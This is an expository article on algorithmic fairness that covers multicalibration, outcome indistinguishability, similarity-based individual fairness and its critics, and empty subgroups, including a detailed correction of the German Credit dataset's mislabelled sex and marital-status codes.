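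A model needs even more data if it predicts several related quantities. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital predicting the average length of a patient's stay, how much it varies, and how often stays are unusually long. For k linked quantities, where k is at least two, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε^(k+2) records. With three quantities, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

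A natural measure of how far a model is from being multicalibrated is the smallest average change to its scores that would make it perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, prove that in some cases no finite amount of data is enough to estimate this distance.

Suppose a lender has three equally common types of applicant, with repayment rates of 20%, 80% and 20%. One protected group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A score of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so its distance is zero.

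Now suppose type 3's true rate is 20.001%. The average in the second group is then slightly above 50%, and no single score is exactly right for both groups. The only perfectly multicalibrated scores are now the three true rates, so this tiny change has increased the distance from the lender's scores to perfectly multicalibrated ones from zero to about 30 points. However many records the auditor has, type 3's rate could differ from 20% by an amount too small to detect.

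Derhake and colleagues propose two equivalent measures that can be estimated from data. One smooths out these jumps, and the other also requires calibration where groups overlap. In the example, type 2 is the overlap, so the lender's 50% score is wrong for it in both cases and the distance is always about 30 points. The drawback is that the overlaps are smaller than the original groups, and there can be far more of them.

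### Scores that no available test can refute

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues introduced a related guarantee of the same name, which compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from a model's scores. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a method can count as secure if no practical test can distinguish its output from random noise.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic version. A computer picks a person at random and gives a test that person's profile, together with either the real outcome or a simulated one. If the person's score is 30%, the simulated outcome is "repays" 30% of the time. The model passes if, for every test in a chosen collection,

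|P(test accepts a real outcome) − P(test accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a test accepts a case only if the applicant is a renter under 30 who scores 30% and repays. Before the correction, 100 of the lender's 2,000 applicants were renters under 30 with that score. Half of them would really repay, so the test would accept 2.5% of real cases. In the simulated cases only 30% of them would repay, so it would accept 1.5%. The test would reveal the error if ε were less than the difference of one percentage point.

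This test must use the person's score as well as the profile. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that multicalibration is equivalent to passing tests that use group membership, the score and the outcome. Tests that can't use the score give a weaker guarantee called multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average score be right in each group. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, but a model gives half of them a score of 0% and the others 100%. The model is multiaccurate for that group because the average is right, even though every score is off by 50 percentage points. More demanding versions allow tests to use the model's code, which can make the guarantee require much more computation.

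A model that passes these tests can still be wrong about everyone. In world B, where a past coin flip fixed each profile's outcome, a 50% score for everyone would almost certainly pass any test designed without knowledge of those flips. Outcome indistinguishability means only that the available tests can't refute the model, not that its individual scores are correct.

### What happens when two models disagree about a person?

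Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same applicant very different scores. A lender could then approve or reject the applicant by choosing which model to use. Roth and colleagues prove that if two models disagree substantially about many people, data can be used to show that at least one model is wrong and to improve it.

Suppose the models differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. These people fall into two groups, those to whom model 1 gives the higher score and those to whom model 2 does. At least one of these groups contains α/2 of the population or more. Within it, the two models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be more than ε/2 from the true rate. Shifting that model's scores for the group reduces its squared error by at least

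(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

For example, model 1 might give 200 of the lender's 2,000 applicants a score of 70%, while model 2 gives them 40%. If 45% of them would repay, model 1 is off by 25 points. Lowering their model 1 scores to 45% reduces that model's squared error by 0.00625 and leaves the two models only 5 points apart. The procedure repeats such corrections until the share of people for whom the models differ by more than ε is below α. It has to stop because neither model's squared error can fall below zero.

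The procedure needs new records that neither model used in training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, it needs 1/(α³ε²) of them, while measuring the average outcome in one group of share α needs 1/(αε²). If α is 5% and ε is 10 points, these formulas give 800,000 and 2,000 records. The number doesn't depend on how detailed the profiles are. Roth and colleagues point out that it would be the same if each profile recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body.

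Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In world B, two lenders who both give everyone a 50% score have nothing to reconcile, although both are wrong about every applicant.

### What does one person gain?

Multicalibration requires an applicant's score to be consistent with the outcomes of many overlapping groups. With the four-fact rules, a woman who scores 30% belongs to 27,405 groups. If enough members of one of these groups have scores similar to hers, multicalibration requires that, in nearly all cases, about 30% of those members repay. A lender can't give her a low score just because her neighbourhood has a low average repayment rate if a few recorded facts put her in a sizeable group of reliable borrowers.

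This protection depends on which groups the developer chose, because the odd-number pattern that can hide gerrymandering can also hide wrong scores. If people repay only when an odd number of five independent, evenly split facts about them are true, exactly half the members of every group defined by four of those facts will repay. A score of 50% for everyone is then perfectly multicalibrated for those groups, even though each applicant is certain either to repay or to default. Adding groups defined by all five facts would expose the error, but those groups would be half the size, and another pattern could depend on six facts.

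Reconciliation instead limits how often the choice of model matters for a person. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree after the procedure. They can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability. They suggest that, because such cases are rare, an organisation could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favourable to the person.

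They also describe a way for people to contest a model. A challenger names a group and argues that the model's average score for it is wrong. If the group is large enough and the data show a substantial error, the model is corrected for all its members. Otherwise the challenge fails. A self-employed loan applicant could therefore get her score changed by showing that the lender's model underestimates self-employed people on average. If she instead bases her challenge on a combination of circumstances that only she has, it will fail because the group is too small, even if her score is wrong.

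## Can treating similar people alike replace comparison between groups?

If a loan applicant's group is too small for her to challenge her rejection using group averages, she may still know of one other applicant with almost the same income and debts who got a loan. Similarity-based fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, relies on such comparisons.

### How close do two decisions have to be?

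The rule needs a similarity metric, which is a function that says how alike two people are for the task at hand. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the formal version. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people on the metric, M(x) the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, and D the difference between two sets of probabilities. Then for every pair of people,

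D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a lender that only approves or refuses, D can be the gap between the two chances of approval.

Suppose a lender's metric adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of difference in annual income and 0.1 for each missed payment. Maria earns $42,000, Joan earns $40,000, and each has missed one payment, so the distance between them is 0.02. If Maria has a 90% chance of approval and Joan 70%, the gap is 0.2, ten times what the rule allows. The lender could comply by raising Joan's chance to 88%, lowering Maria's to 72%, or changing both by smaller amounts. If Joan had missed two more payments, the distance would be 0.22 and the gap of 0.2 would be acceptable. The rule sets only a maximum gap, so the lender could also give them equal chances.

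This metric ignores sex and race, so the lender can't give a black woman a lower chance of a loan than a white man with the same income and payment record. The rule doesn't require any group to be large enough to measure. Like statistical parity, it doesn't refer to outcomes, so an auditor can check a pair without knowing whether either person would repay. But if the metric depends on people's true chances of repayment, the auditor needs to know those chances.

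### Why do the decisions have to be probabilities?

If a lender makes fixed yes-or-no decisions, the gap between any two decisions is either 0 or 1, so the lender must decide the same way about any two people less than 1 apart. Suppose applicants have identical payment records and incomes anywhere from $20,000 to $140,000. The richest and poorest are 1.2 apart, so the lender could approve one and refuse the other if they were the only applicants. But with applicants at every income in between, a lender that approved some and refused others would have to treat two people with almost the same income differently, so it can obey the rule only by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

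Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that constant rules are also the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition in any connected feature space, where any profile can change gradually into any other. If the profiles have gaps between them, fixed decisions can differ between people and still satisfy the condition. For example, a lender that records only home ownership, and whose metric puts owners and non-owners 1 apart, could approve all the owners and nobody else.

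Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that a lender can also break the rule by applying a cut-off to scores that obey it. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50%, someone at 49.9% is refused while someone at 50.1% is approved. The lender could follow the rule by giving each person a chance of approval equal to their score, but two people with a 50% chance each would then get different results half the time. This is fair under the rule because their chances were equal, though the person refused may not be satisfied with that.

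### Tolerating a small share of unfair pairs

The exact rule applies to every possible pair of people. Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona relax it in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018). They allow a small excess, γ, in each gap, and a small share, α, of pairs that exceed even that. For two people drawn at random from the population, with p(x) as the chance of approval for x,

P(|p(x) − p(y)| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α.

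An auditor can check this condition on a sample because the share of violating pairs is an average. If the auditor draws 1,000 separate pairs at random and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs are violations. The same sample provides much weaker evidence about the exact rule. If one pair in 100,000 violated it, the auditor would still find no violations 99% of the time.

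A very flexible model could treat everyone in its training data consistently but everyone else erratically. Rothblum and Yona prove that the relaxed guarantee carries over from the training data to the population if the class of possible models is simple enough. They also give efficient training methods for linear and logistic models. Enforcing the exact rule, they show, can make even simple learning problems computationally intractable.

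However, the tolerance can leave individuals unprotected. The example lender's 2,000 applicants form 1,999,000 pairs. If it treats ten people unfairly compared with all the others, 19,900 pairs violate the rule, which is just under 1%, so a tolerance of 1% would allow this. The tolerance is also a share of all pairs, including pairs of people so different that the rule hardly restricts how the lender treats them. If only one pair in 200 is close enough for the rule to matter, a lender with a 1% tolerance can ignore the rule.

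### What can two people prove?

Ben-David and colleagues ask what makes a fairness definition individual. They imagine a university that rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar institution. This suggests the university misjudged the applicant, but not that it was unfair. The applicant has a better case for unfairness after learning that the university accepted a friend from the same school with lower grades and test scores.

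They therefore require every fairness definition, for groups or individuals, to be based on comparison. If everyone in a population has the same profile, there is nobody different to compare them with, so any decision rule counts as fair. A decision about one person can be unfair only in relation to decisions about others, though it can be wrong on its own. They also require that a rule's fairness depend only on how it treats people in the population.

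Ben-David and colleagues argue that individual fairness is distinctive because a small set of people can prove a violation. A definition has this property if there is a fixed number k such that, for every unfair rule, some set of at most k people can prove that it mistreats someone. Their proof must still hold if they are placed in a different population, however the rule treats everyone else in it. For similarity-based fairness, k is 2. If Maria and Joan show that their chances are too far apart, the lender's rule is unfair regardless of any facts about other applicants.

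Statistical parity doesn't have this property. Suppose a lender has only two applicants, and approves the man and refuses the woman. The approval rate is 100% for men and 0% for women, so parity fails. If the lender then refuses a second man and approves a second woman, both rates become 50% and parity holds, although the decisions about the first two people haven't changed.

The number of people needed to show a violation varies among individual definitions. It is also two (k = 2) for the rule, studied by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, that a worse applicant should never have a better chance than a better one. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a third definition, under which anyone whose profile lies between those of approved applicants should also be approved. If a lender approves people who earn $30,000 and $50,000 but refuses someone who earns $40,000 and is otherwise the same, those three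 people show a violation. With two numerical features, it can take four people, with three approved applicants forming a triangle around the one refused. In general, d features require at most d + 2 people. This definition makes sense only if more of each feature consistently makes a person a better or a worse candidate.

By this account, a statistic for a group of one doesn't measure fairness. If a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, that person's error rate is 100%, but this shows only that the lender made a mistake. Comparing that rate with another person's does raise a question of fairness, but a different one from whether similar people get similar decisions. When each group is one person, statistical parity is violated whenever two people have different chances of approval, even if one is rich and the other is bankrupt. Similarity-based fairness is violated only if the gap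 in their chances is too large given how different the two people are.

An auditor can prove that a lender breaks the rule by finding two similar people who got very different decisions. Checking a sample cannot prove that the lender always follows the rule, because someone outside the sample could closely resemble someone in it and get a very different decision. If exactly one pair in a population of a million violates the rule, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a one-in-a-million chance of including both of them.

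An auditor can sometimes prove compliance by examining the model itself. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income raises the chance of approval by half a percentage point, each missed payment lowers it by 5 points, and nothing else affects it. Under the example metric, no pair of profiles can then violate the rule, even if no real person has those profiles. Proving a violation may also require access to the model. If the lender draws lots, an auditor can't tell from one approval and one refusal whether the two people had different chances.

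Ben-David and colleagues also want a definition to identify who has been mistreated. The original rule can show that Maria's and Joan's chances of approval are too far apart, but not whether Joan's are too low or Maria's too high. Specifying that approval is better than refusal identifies Joan as the injured party, which she would need to show in a legal claim.

Knowing who is worse off also affects how bad a violation looks. Suppose 100 applicants are all similar and a lender approves one and refuses 99. One measure that Ben-David and colleagues propose counts 99% of the applicants as mistreated, because each of them was refused while a similar applicant was approved. Another counts only 1% of the decisions as needing to change, because refusing the approved applicant would satisfy the rule. That change would make one person worse off and nobody better off.

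### Who decides which people are similar?

Comparing two people can prove a violation only after someone has chosen a metric of similarity. Fleisher reports that Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation society could agree on, and hoped that a system for diagnosing heart patients might supply a metric for medicine. Fleisher objects that a diagnostic system is unlikely to contain the moral judgments a fairness metric needs.

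Fleisher illustrates this with two universities, each of which uses a model trained on its past admissions. One has favoured white applicants, and its model's preference for them predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. It might treat a black applicant with 1250 on the SAT, a US admissions test, as similar to a white applicant with 1400. For each university, someone could construct a similarity metric that makes its decisions count as fair. Fleisher concludes that treating similar people alike can't define fairness, because choosing between the metrics already requires a view about what is fair.

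A defender could reply that the metric is still useful as a record of moral judgments. Once people agree on how much a missed payment should matter, they can use the rule to find decisions that contradict their agreement. Fleisher finds this reply promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists, but it makes the rule a way to apply a theory of fairness rather than a theory itself.

Researchers have tried to learn metrics by asking people which applicants are similar, or which decisions look unfair. Averaging many answers reduces random error. If each judge's estimate of a distance is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically off by 1 point. But if the judges all share a 5-point bias against some applicants, the average has the same bias. Fleisher argues that people share many such biases, including unconscious ones about race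 and gender. He recommends checking a learned metric against group statistics, which may reveal a bias invisible in any one comparison.

Some methods avoid a full metric, which would assign a distance to every pair of people. Ben-David and colleagues describe one that records only which pairs a human judge considers similar, and others in which a judge flags unfair decisions as the system makes them. These judgments are easier to make, but the results still depend on the judge.

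An algorithm could choose the metric instead, for example by giving the most weight to the facts that best predict repayment. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, sees a regress in this. The lender needs the metric to check whether one predictive algorithm is fair, but the metric comes from a second predictive algorithm, which would need checking too. Several models can also be equally accurate while relying on different facts, so each would suggest a different metric. Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting applicants choose among the metrics, but this may not help. Eva imagines a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations and picks a metric that can't detect racial bias.

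Some tasks may have no accurate metric. In another of Fleisher's examples, a university has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has done charity work and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which improves her application, but the committee still can't decide. Suppose a metric measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student, and being undecided means that two distances are equal. Then Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was before the second test, and also as far as Claire is after it. No metric can meet both conditions, because the higher score moved Claire closer to the ideal.

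The example is a stronger objection to an exact metric than to a rough one. If 20 SAT points correspond to a distance of 0.01, ignoring them changes the permitted gap in admission chances by only one percentage point. Deciding how far apart to place charity work and science prizes is a larger difficulty, because that choice could change the gap much more. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which would leave some people unranked against each other. This would restrict decisions less, because a ranking does not measure the size of a difference.

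### Can a lender obey the rule and still be unfair?

A university that rejects everybody follows the rule of treating similar people alike. Fleisher argues that qualified applicants could still rightly call this unfair, so the rule can't be sufficient for fairness. In his second case, a court's risk-scoring system satisfies the rule, and then its designers raise every defendant's score by the same amount for no reason. The system still satisfies the rule because the differences between defendants' scores haven't changed.

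On Ben-David and colleagues' account, these cases would be wrong but not unfair, because nobody is treated worse than anyone else. Fleisher rejects a similar reply, arguing that fairness also requires decisions that people couldn't reasonably reject. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "fair", but it matters in practice because an auditor who checks only comparisons between people would pass both systems.

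Räz shows that a lender can obey the rule and still harm one group more than another by shrinking differences between people in a range of scores where that group is concentrated. Suppose the lender sets the following chances of approval, which obey the rule.

| | Original chances | Original average | New chances | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Half 50%, half 70% | 60% | Half 40%, half 60% | 50% |
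| Group 2 | Half 30%, half 90% | 60% | Half 30%, half 80% | 55% |

The lender lowers every chance between 40% and 50% to 40%, subtracts 10 points from every chance above 50%, and leaves the rest unchanged. No gap between any two people grows, so the new chances still obey the rule. But the groups had equal average chances before, and now Group 1's average is 5 points lower because the change reduced the chances of everyone in Group 1 and only half of Group 2.

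A lender can also reverse the order of some applicants. Suppose it replaces each chance between 50% and 60% with 100% minus that chance. Someone with a 60% chance drops to 40%, while someone with a 50% chance stays there. They are still 10 points apart, but the better applicant now has the lower chance. To keep the other gaps from growing, the lender subtracts 20 points from every chance above 60%. A rule against preferring worse applicants would forbid this reversal but not the first manipulation, which never puts a worse applicant ahead of a better one.

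These manipulations work only if the groups' scores have different distributions. They also lower the chances of many people outside the target group, which makes them less useful to a lender that wants to harm only that group. Räz notes that the first kind of manipulation could happen by accident, for example when a developer sorts scores into bands. Comparing group averages could reveal the resulting gap, so he recommends using both kinds of test.

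The choice of metric can make the rule either very strict or meaningless. If the metric puts everyone at distance zero, everyone must have the same chance of approval, which is what statistical parity requires at the one-person limit. If it puts any two different profiles at distance 1 and each person's profile is unique, every decision rule passes. Räz points out that a DNA sequence, a fingerprint or a photograph of a face would make profiles unique. More detailed records therefore weaken the rule if the metric gives a lot of weight to what distinguishes people.

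Supporters of the rule could answer that its purpose is to make a lender choose a sensible metric and so state openly which differences matter. Räz accepts that openness has value but questions why it must take the form of a metric. A lender could also state, for instance, that it will preserve the order of applicants or keep group averages close.

### Is it a group comparison after all?

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, questions whether similarity-based fairness treats people as individuals. A model gives everyone with the same recorded facts the same prediction, based on how earlier people with those facts behaved. Binns calls this "akin to a kind of group generalisation", where each group consists of the people at one point on the metric. Individual judgment would consider each case on its own and allow for facts that nobody thought to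 record, which is a reason to keep a human decision-maker involved.

Räz disagrees because sufficiently detailed records can distinguish any two people, which permits treating them differently. But his example uses the metric under which every decision rule passes. Under a metric that restricts the lender, some different people must count as similar, which supports Binns's point.

Eva argues instead that group tests can serve the same purpose as the similarity rule without a metric for individuals. His proposal, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Half of this requirement, that the score difference be no larger than the base rate difference, applies the similarity rule to groups instead of people. The example lender passes, because men's average score is 60% and women's is 50%, the same as the shares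 who would repay. The test applies to scores, so it doesn't detect that the lender's approval rates differ by 20 points.

Base rates are a natural measure of how similar two groups are, but a single person has no comparable statistic, which is why Eva describes individuals as statistically atomic. However, an auditor has to estimate base rates from data, and the estimates become less reliable as the groups shrink. This reduces the advantage of base rates over a similarity metric for individuals.

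Eva acknowledges that averages can hide unfairness within a group. Suppose the lender swaps the scores of two women, giving 30% to one who would repay and 80% to one who would default. The women's average stays at 50%, so the swap doesn't affect base rate tracking. Eva replies that other group tests, such as equal error rates, would detect the problem in realistic cases where a lender swaps many scores. But they would miss a single swap, because it would raise the women's false negative rate only from 36% to 36.2%, and the margin of error with 500 women who would repay is about 3.5 points.

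The woman who lost her good score could point to a similar applicant who kept one as proof of her case, but Eva objects that this proves nothing without a defensible metric of similarity. Any reasonable metric would put two people close together if they match in every respect that anyone proposes to count, so the objection has less force in that case. It has more force when they differ in several ways and the result depends on how much each difference matters.

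### Does the rule conflict with equal rates for groups?

If the example lender used its lottery among low-scoring women to achieve statistical parity, each of them would have a one-in-three chance of a loan, while men with the same score would have no chance. If the metric ignores sex, the distance between a man and a woman with the same profile is zero, so the 33-point gap in their chances breaks the similarity rule.

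Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a general version of this argument. When scores are related to group membership, any adjustment that removes the relationship must give people with the same score different results depending on their group. Loosening the similarity rule to allow larger gaps in proportion to distance doesn't help, because the distance between two people with the same score is zero, so the allowed gap between their results is still zero.

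Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness comes from different beliefs about why groups differ, not from different principles. He imagines a bank whose clerks have been more lenient with men who pay late. If the bank considers the resulting difference between men's and women's records unjust, it can adjust its similarity metric so that a woman with two recorded late payments counts as similar to a man with one. It could also require statistical parity for the same reason. If the bank believes the difference comes from choices people are responsible for, it can use the unadjusted records in its metric and, for the same reason, require equal calibration for the groups.

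This explains why people disagree about the lender's lottery, but two tests based on the same belief may still not agree exactly. To justify the lottery, an adjusted metric would have to put a man and a woman with the same recorded profile at least 0.33 apart. Evidence about lenient clerks might support a smaller adjustment, which would justify only part of the increase in women's approvals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define similarity using only facts other than the protected attributes, so they already assume the unadjusted metric.

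The approaches can be combined by counting individual violations by group. Ben-David and colleagues suggest comparing how often members of each group can point to a similar person who got a better decision. If 12% of a lender's female applicants could do so and only 4% of its male applicants, the comparison would show a disparity and identify the women with a complaint. This works only if the definition identifies who is worse off in each pair. Otherwise, a violation between a man and a woman would count equally against both groups.

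Most existing methods build both aims into training. Of the 16 works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues list in their survey, about 60% intervene at that stage, and the most common technique is to minimise a total such as

prediction error + λ₁ × gap between groups + λ₂ × inconsistency between similar people.

The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₁ gives priority to equal rates for groups, and a larger λ₂ to consistency between people. The survey found little guidance on how to choose these weights or relate them to legal requirements. Researchers have tested most of the methods on the same few datasets, especially Adult, COMPAS and German credit records. Most methods also need everyone's protected attributes during training. Some researchers dispute that the two aims must conflict and attribute part of the trade-off to biased data.

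A weighted total also doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will get similar decisions. Suppose the inconsistency term is the average excess gap over all pairs of the lender's 2,000 applicants. If one woman's chance of approval were 18 points further from everyone else's than the rule allows, the average would rise by only 0.018 points. Correcting this would do little to lower the total that training minimizes, even though she could prove the violation by comparing herself with any of the other 1,999 applicants.

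## What if the data contain nobody from the group?

Suppose the 2,000 applicants include no widows under 30. The approval rate for young widows is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so it can't be compared with any other group's rate. An undefined rate isn't a fairness violation, although Balashankar and Lees wrote that no accurate classifier can be fair when a subgroup has no members. If no young widows exist, the lender can't have mistreated any. If some exist but haven't applied, the lender's rule might treat them well or badly. You can't tell which from the records, because they contain no decision about a young widow to compare with the decision a similar applicant got.

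What the lender should do depends on why the group is empty.

| Why the group is empty | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sampled its members | A file of approved loans omits everyone the bank refused | Collect data from the group |
| Its members are in the data under another label | A form has no box for Pacific Islanders | Correct the labels |
| Its members are too rare to collect in useful numbers | A country has four young widows who want a loan | Review each case individually |
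| It has no members | Five-year-old veterans | Drop the group if it is impossible, or else check how the rule would treat a member |

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, describes gaps in two datasets that fairness researchers often use. The German Credit records cover only people to whom a bank granted loans, and COMPAS has no race category for Pacific Islanders. A group's absence from records of approved loans is especially suspicious, because a bank that refused every young widow would have no young widows in those records.

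Statisticians traditionally divide empty combinations into structural zeros, which can't occur, and sampling zeros, which could have occurred but didn't because the sample was small or the combination rare. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) suggests finer distinctions, since a combination can be logically possible but absent from a particular population, or nobody may know whether it exists there. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* similarly discusses zeros that could be of either kind.

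*Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024) reports that impossible combinations often make up more than 90–95% of all combinations in real datasets, and that ignoring them can badly distort a statistical model. If a model gives each of 950,000 impossible combinations a probability of one in ten million, it implies that 9.5% of the population consists of people who can't exist. But someone has to decide which combinations are impossible. One of the paper's examples is a pregnant male, yet a transgender man whose record lists him as male can be pregnant, and a hospital that treated the combination as an error could delete a real patient's record.

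A short calculation shows when an empty group should surprise an auditor. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of its members is

(1 − p)^n.

If a group has a 0.1% share, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 applicants includes nobody from it is 13.5%, so the absence of young widows could easily be luck. For a group with a 1% share, the chance is about two in a billion. An auditor who finds nobody from the group among 2,000 randomly sampled people can be 95% confident that its share is below 0.15%. If outside knowledge makes such a small share implausible, something is wrong with either the sampling or the labels.

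### Were the single women really missing?

Balashankar and Lees's main example of an empty group comes from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s. They treated sex and marital status as protected attributes and found no records of single women. They concluded that no model, however complex, could be fully fair with respect to these attributes, and that the obvious first step was to collect more data. They turned to similarity-based fairness for cases where the true population of a subgroup "simply does not exist".

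But the data do include single women. The file combines sex and marital status in one code, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, originally published it with an incorrect list of codes. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected the list using German-language sources. The documentation of the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), says the older version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information".

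| Code | Records | Original documentation | Corrected documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Divorced, separated or married women, and single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |
| 5 | 0 | Single women | No such code |

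The 92 people whom Balashankar and Lees list as married men are therefore the single women they thought were missing. A German code table, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, confirms the number. In it, single women account for 8.33% of the 300 bad loans and 9.57% of the 700 good ones, or 25 and 67 people, for a total of 92. Balashankar and Lees posted their paper in October 2019, a month before the repository released the corrected data.

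The mistake affects far more than one example. Code 2 covers both women and single men, so nobody can recover each borrower's sex from the file, though researchers have often tried. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, while the Hamburg table implies 198 women and 802 men, with 204 of the 310 supposed women being single men.

| | Women: bad loans | Men: bad loans |
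|---|---|---|
| Original codes | 109 of 310 (35.2%) | 191 of 690 (27.7%) |
| Hamburg table | 59 of 198 (29.8%) | 241 of 802 (30.0%) |

The original codes show a gap of 7.5 percentage points between the sexes, which almost disappears with the corrected totals. The corrected totals are imperfect because the code table has no category for widowed women, but a study of sex discrimination that uses the original codes largely compares single men with married men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises fairness researchers not to use sex from this file. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still makes the error of sorting the borrowers into men and women, and it names "female single" as one of the categories it combines.

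Anyone who finds an empty group should therefore check the labels before collecting more data or choosing another definition of fairness. The original German Credit documentation contained several warning signs. If the file were a random sample, the absence of single women among its 1,000 borrowers would suggest that they made up less than 0.3% of the bank's borrowers. The bank oversampled bad loans, but that alone could hardly explain why there were none. The documentation also implied that 548 borrowers were single men and only 92 were married or widowed men, although the median age was 33. It further implied that more than 95% of borrowers were foreign workers.

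No statistical test on the file alone could have proved the error, because swapping two labels leaves all the numbers unchanged. Someone had to compare the documentation with other sources to prove it.

An auditor's simplifications can also hide a group. For the Adult census data, Balashankar and Lees report results for black women, white women, black men and white men. These four groups add up to 32,561 people, which is every record in the training file, according to *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023). But Adult also has other racial categories, including one for Asian and Pacific Islander people, so people in those categories must have been counted in the four groups, apparently as "black". The results therefore don't show Asian women as a group, even though they are in the data.

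### Which groups need more data?

Balashankar and Lees wanted to identify the groups from which a developer should collect more records. They used Rothblum and Yona's relaxed similarity rule. A model may pass this test on its training data and do worse on the population. For linear models, which add up a weighted score from a person's features, they calculate that the number of records needed to limit the deterioration is proportional to

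R²φ² × ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² × ε_γ²).

R is the length of the longest feature profile when each profile is written as a vector, and φ measures the size of the model's weights. ε_α is the permitted increase in the share of unfair pairs, ε_γ is the permitted increase in the excess gap, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

They trained a separate logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, on each group and used it to calculate R and φ. They then compared the groups' ranking by how many records each needed with their ranking by size. In the table below, a rank of 1 means the largest group or the greatest need, and the descriptions of the German groups follow the corrected codes.

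| Group | Records | Rank by size | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: black women | 2,129 | 4 | 4 |
| Adult: white women | 8,642 | 2 | 2 |
| Adult: black men | 2,616 | 3 | 1 |
| Adult: white men | 19,174 | 1 | 3 |
| German: divorced or separated men | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| German: non-single women and single men | 310 | 2 | 1 |
| German: married or widowed men | 548 | 1 | 3 |
| German: single women | 92 | 3 | 4 |

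On Adult, they conclude that a developer should collect more records from black men than from white women or white men. On German Credit, they recommend collecting more new records from separated and married women than from single men, but they relied on incorrect labels. Under the corrected labels, the first group is two-thirds single men and the second is married and widowed men, so a developer who followed the advice would have looked for the wrong people.

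The ranking has problems even with correct labels. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so, as Balashankar and Lees acknowledge, it can order the groups but can't be used to tell whether black men need 3,000 records or 3 million. They call the result a lower bound on the records required, but the theorem behind it proves only that a certain number is enough, not that fewer would fail. A group that ranks higher therefore doesn't necessarily need more data. The theorem also covers only linear models, and their analysis excludes neural networks.

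A more surprising weakness is that the formula ranks the German single women last for new data, even though the model had learned almost nothing that distinguished one from another. Their published complexity figure, Rφ divided by the square root of the group's size, is only 0.001, so the model's scores for any two of the 92 women could differ by less than one percentage point. A model that gives everyone nearly the same score automatically treats similar people alike, and it takes hardly any data to show this.

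Balashankar and Lees also cite a bound with an actual number, though it concerns accuracy and not similarity. To keep the error below ε in each of k groups, a model with d features may need at least

d × k × (1 − δ) / (4ε)

records in total. For German Credit, with 61 features and four groups, setting ε and δ at 5% gives about 1,160, slightly more than the file contains. Their own evaluation omits the 4 from the denominator, which would make the figure about 4,640. Neither version shows which group is short of records.

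The ranking can't be calculated for an empty group, because R comes from the group's longest profile and φ from a model trained on its members. The method can help a developer think about small groups, but it doesn't answer Balashankar and Lees's question about groups that don't exist.

### Collecting data from the people who are missing

If a group's members exist and the labels are right, the developer can find them and collect their data. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes a method for this. One algorithm finds combinations of attributes with too few records and reports only the broadest. If there are too few widows, for instance, it doesn't also list young widows or self-employed widows, who must be scarce too. A human expert then writes rules to exclude invalid combinations, such as five-year-old veterans, and a second algorithm selects which combinations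 to collect.

Targeted collection can save a lot of work. Measuring a group's approval rate to within 10 percentage points, with 90% confidence, takes about 67 people from that group. If young widows are 0.1% of applicants, the lender would need about 67,000 applications to get that many by chance, but only about 67 if it recruited young widows directly.

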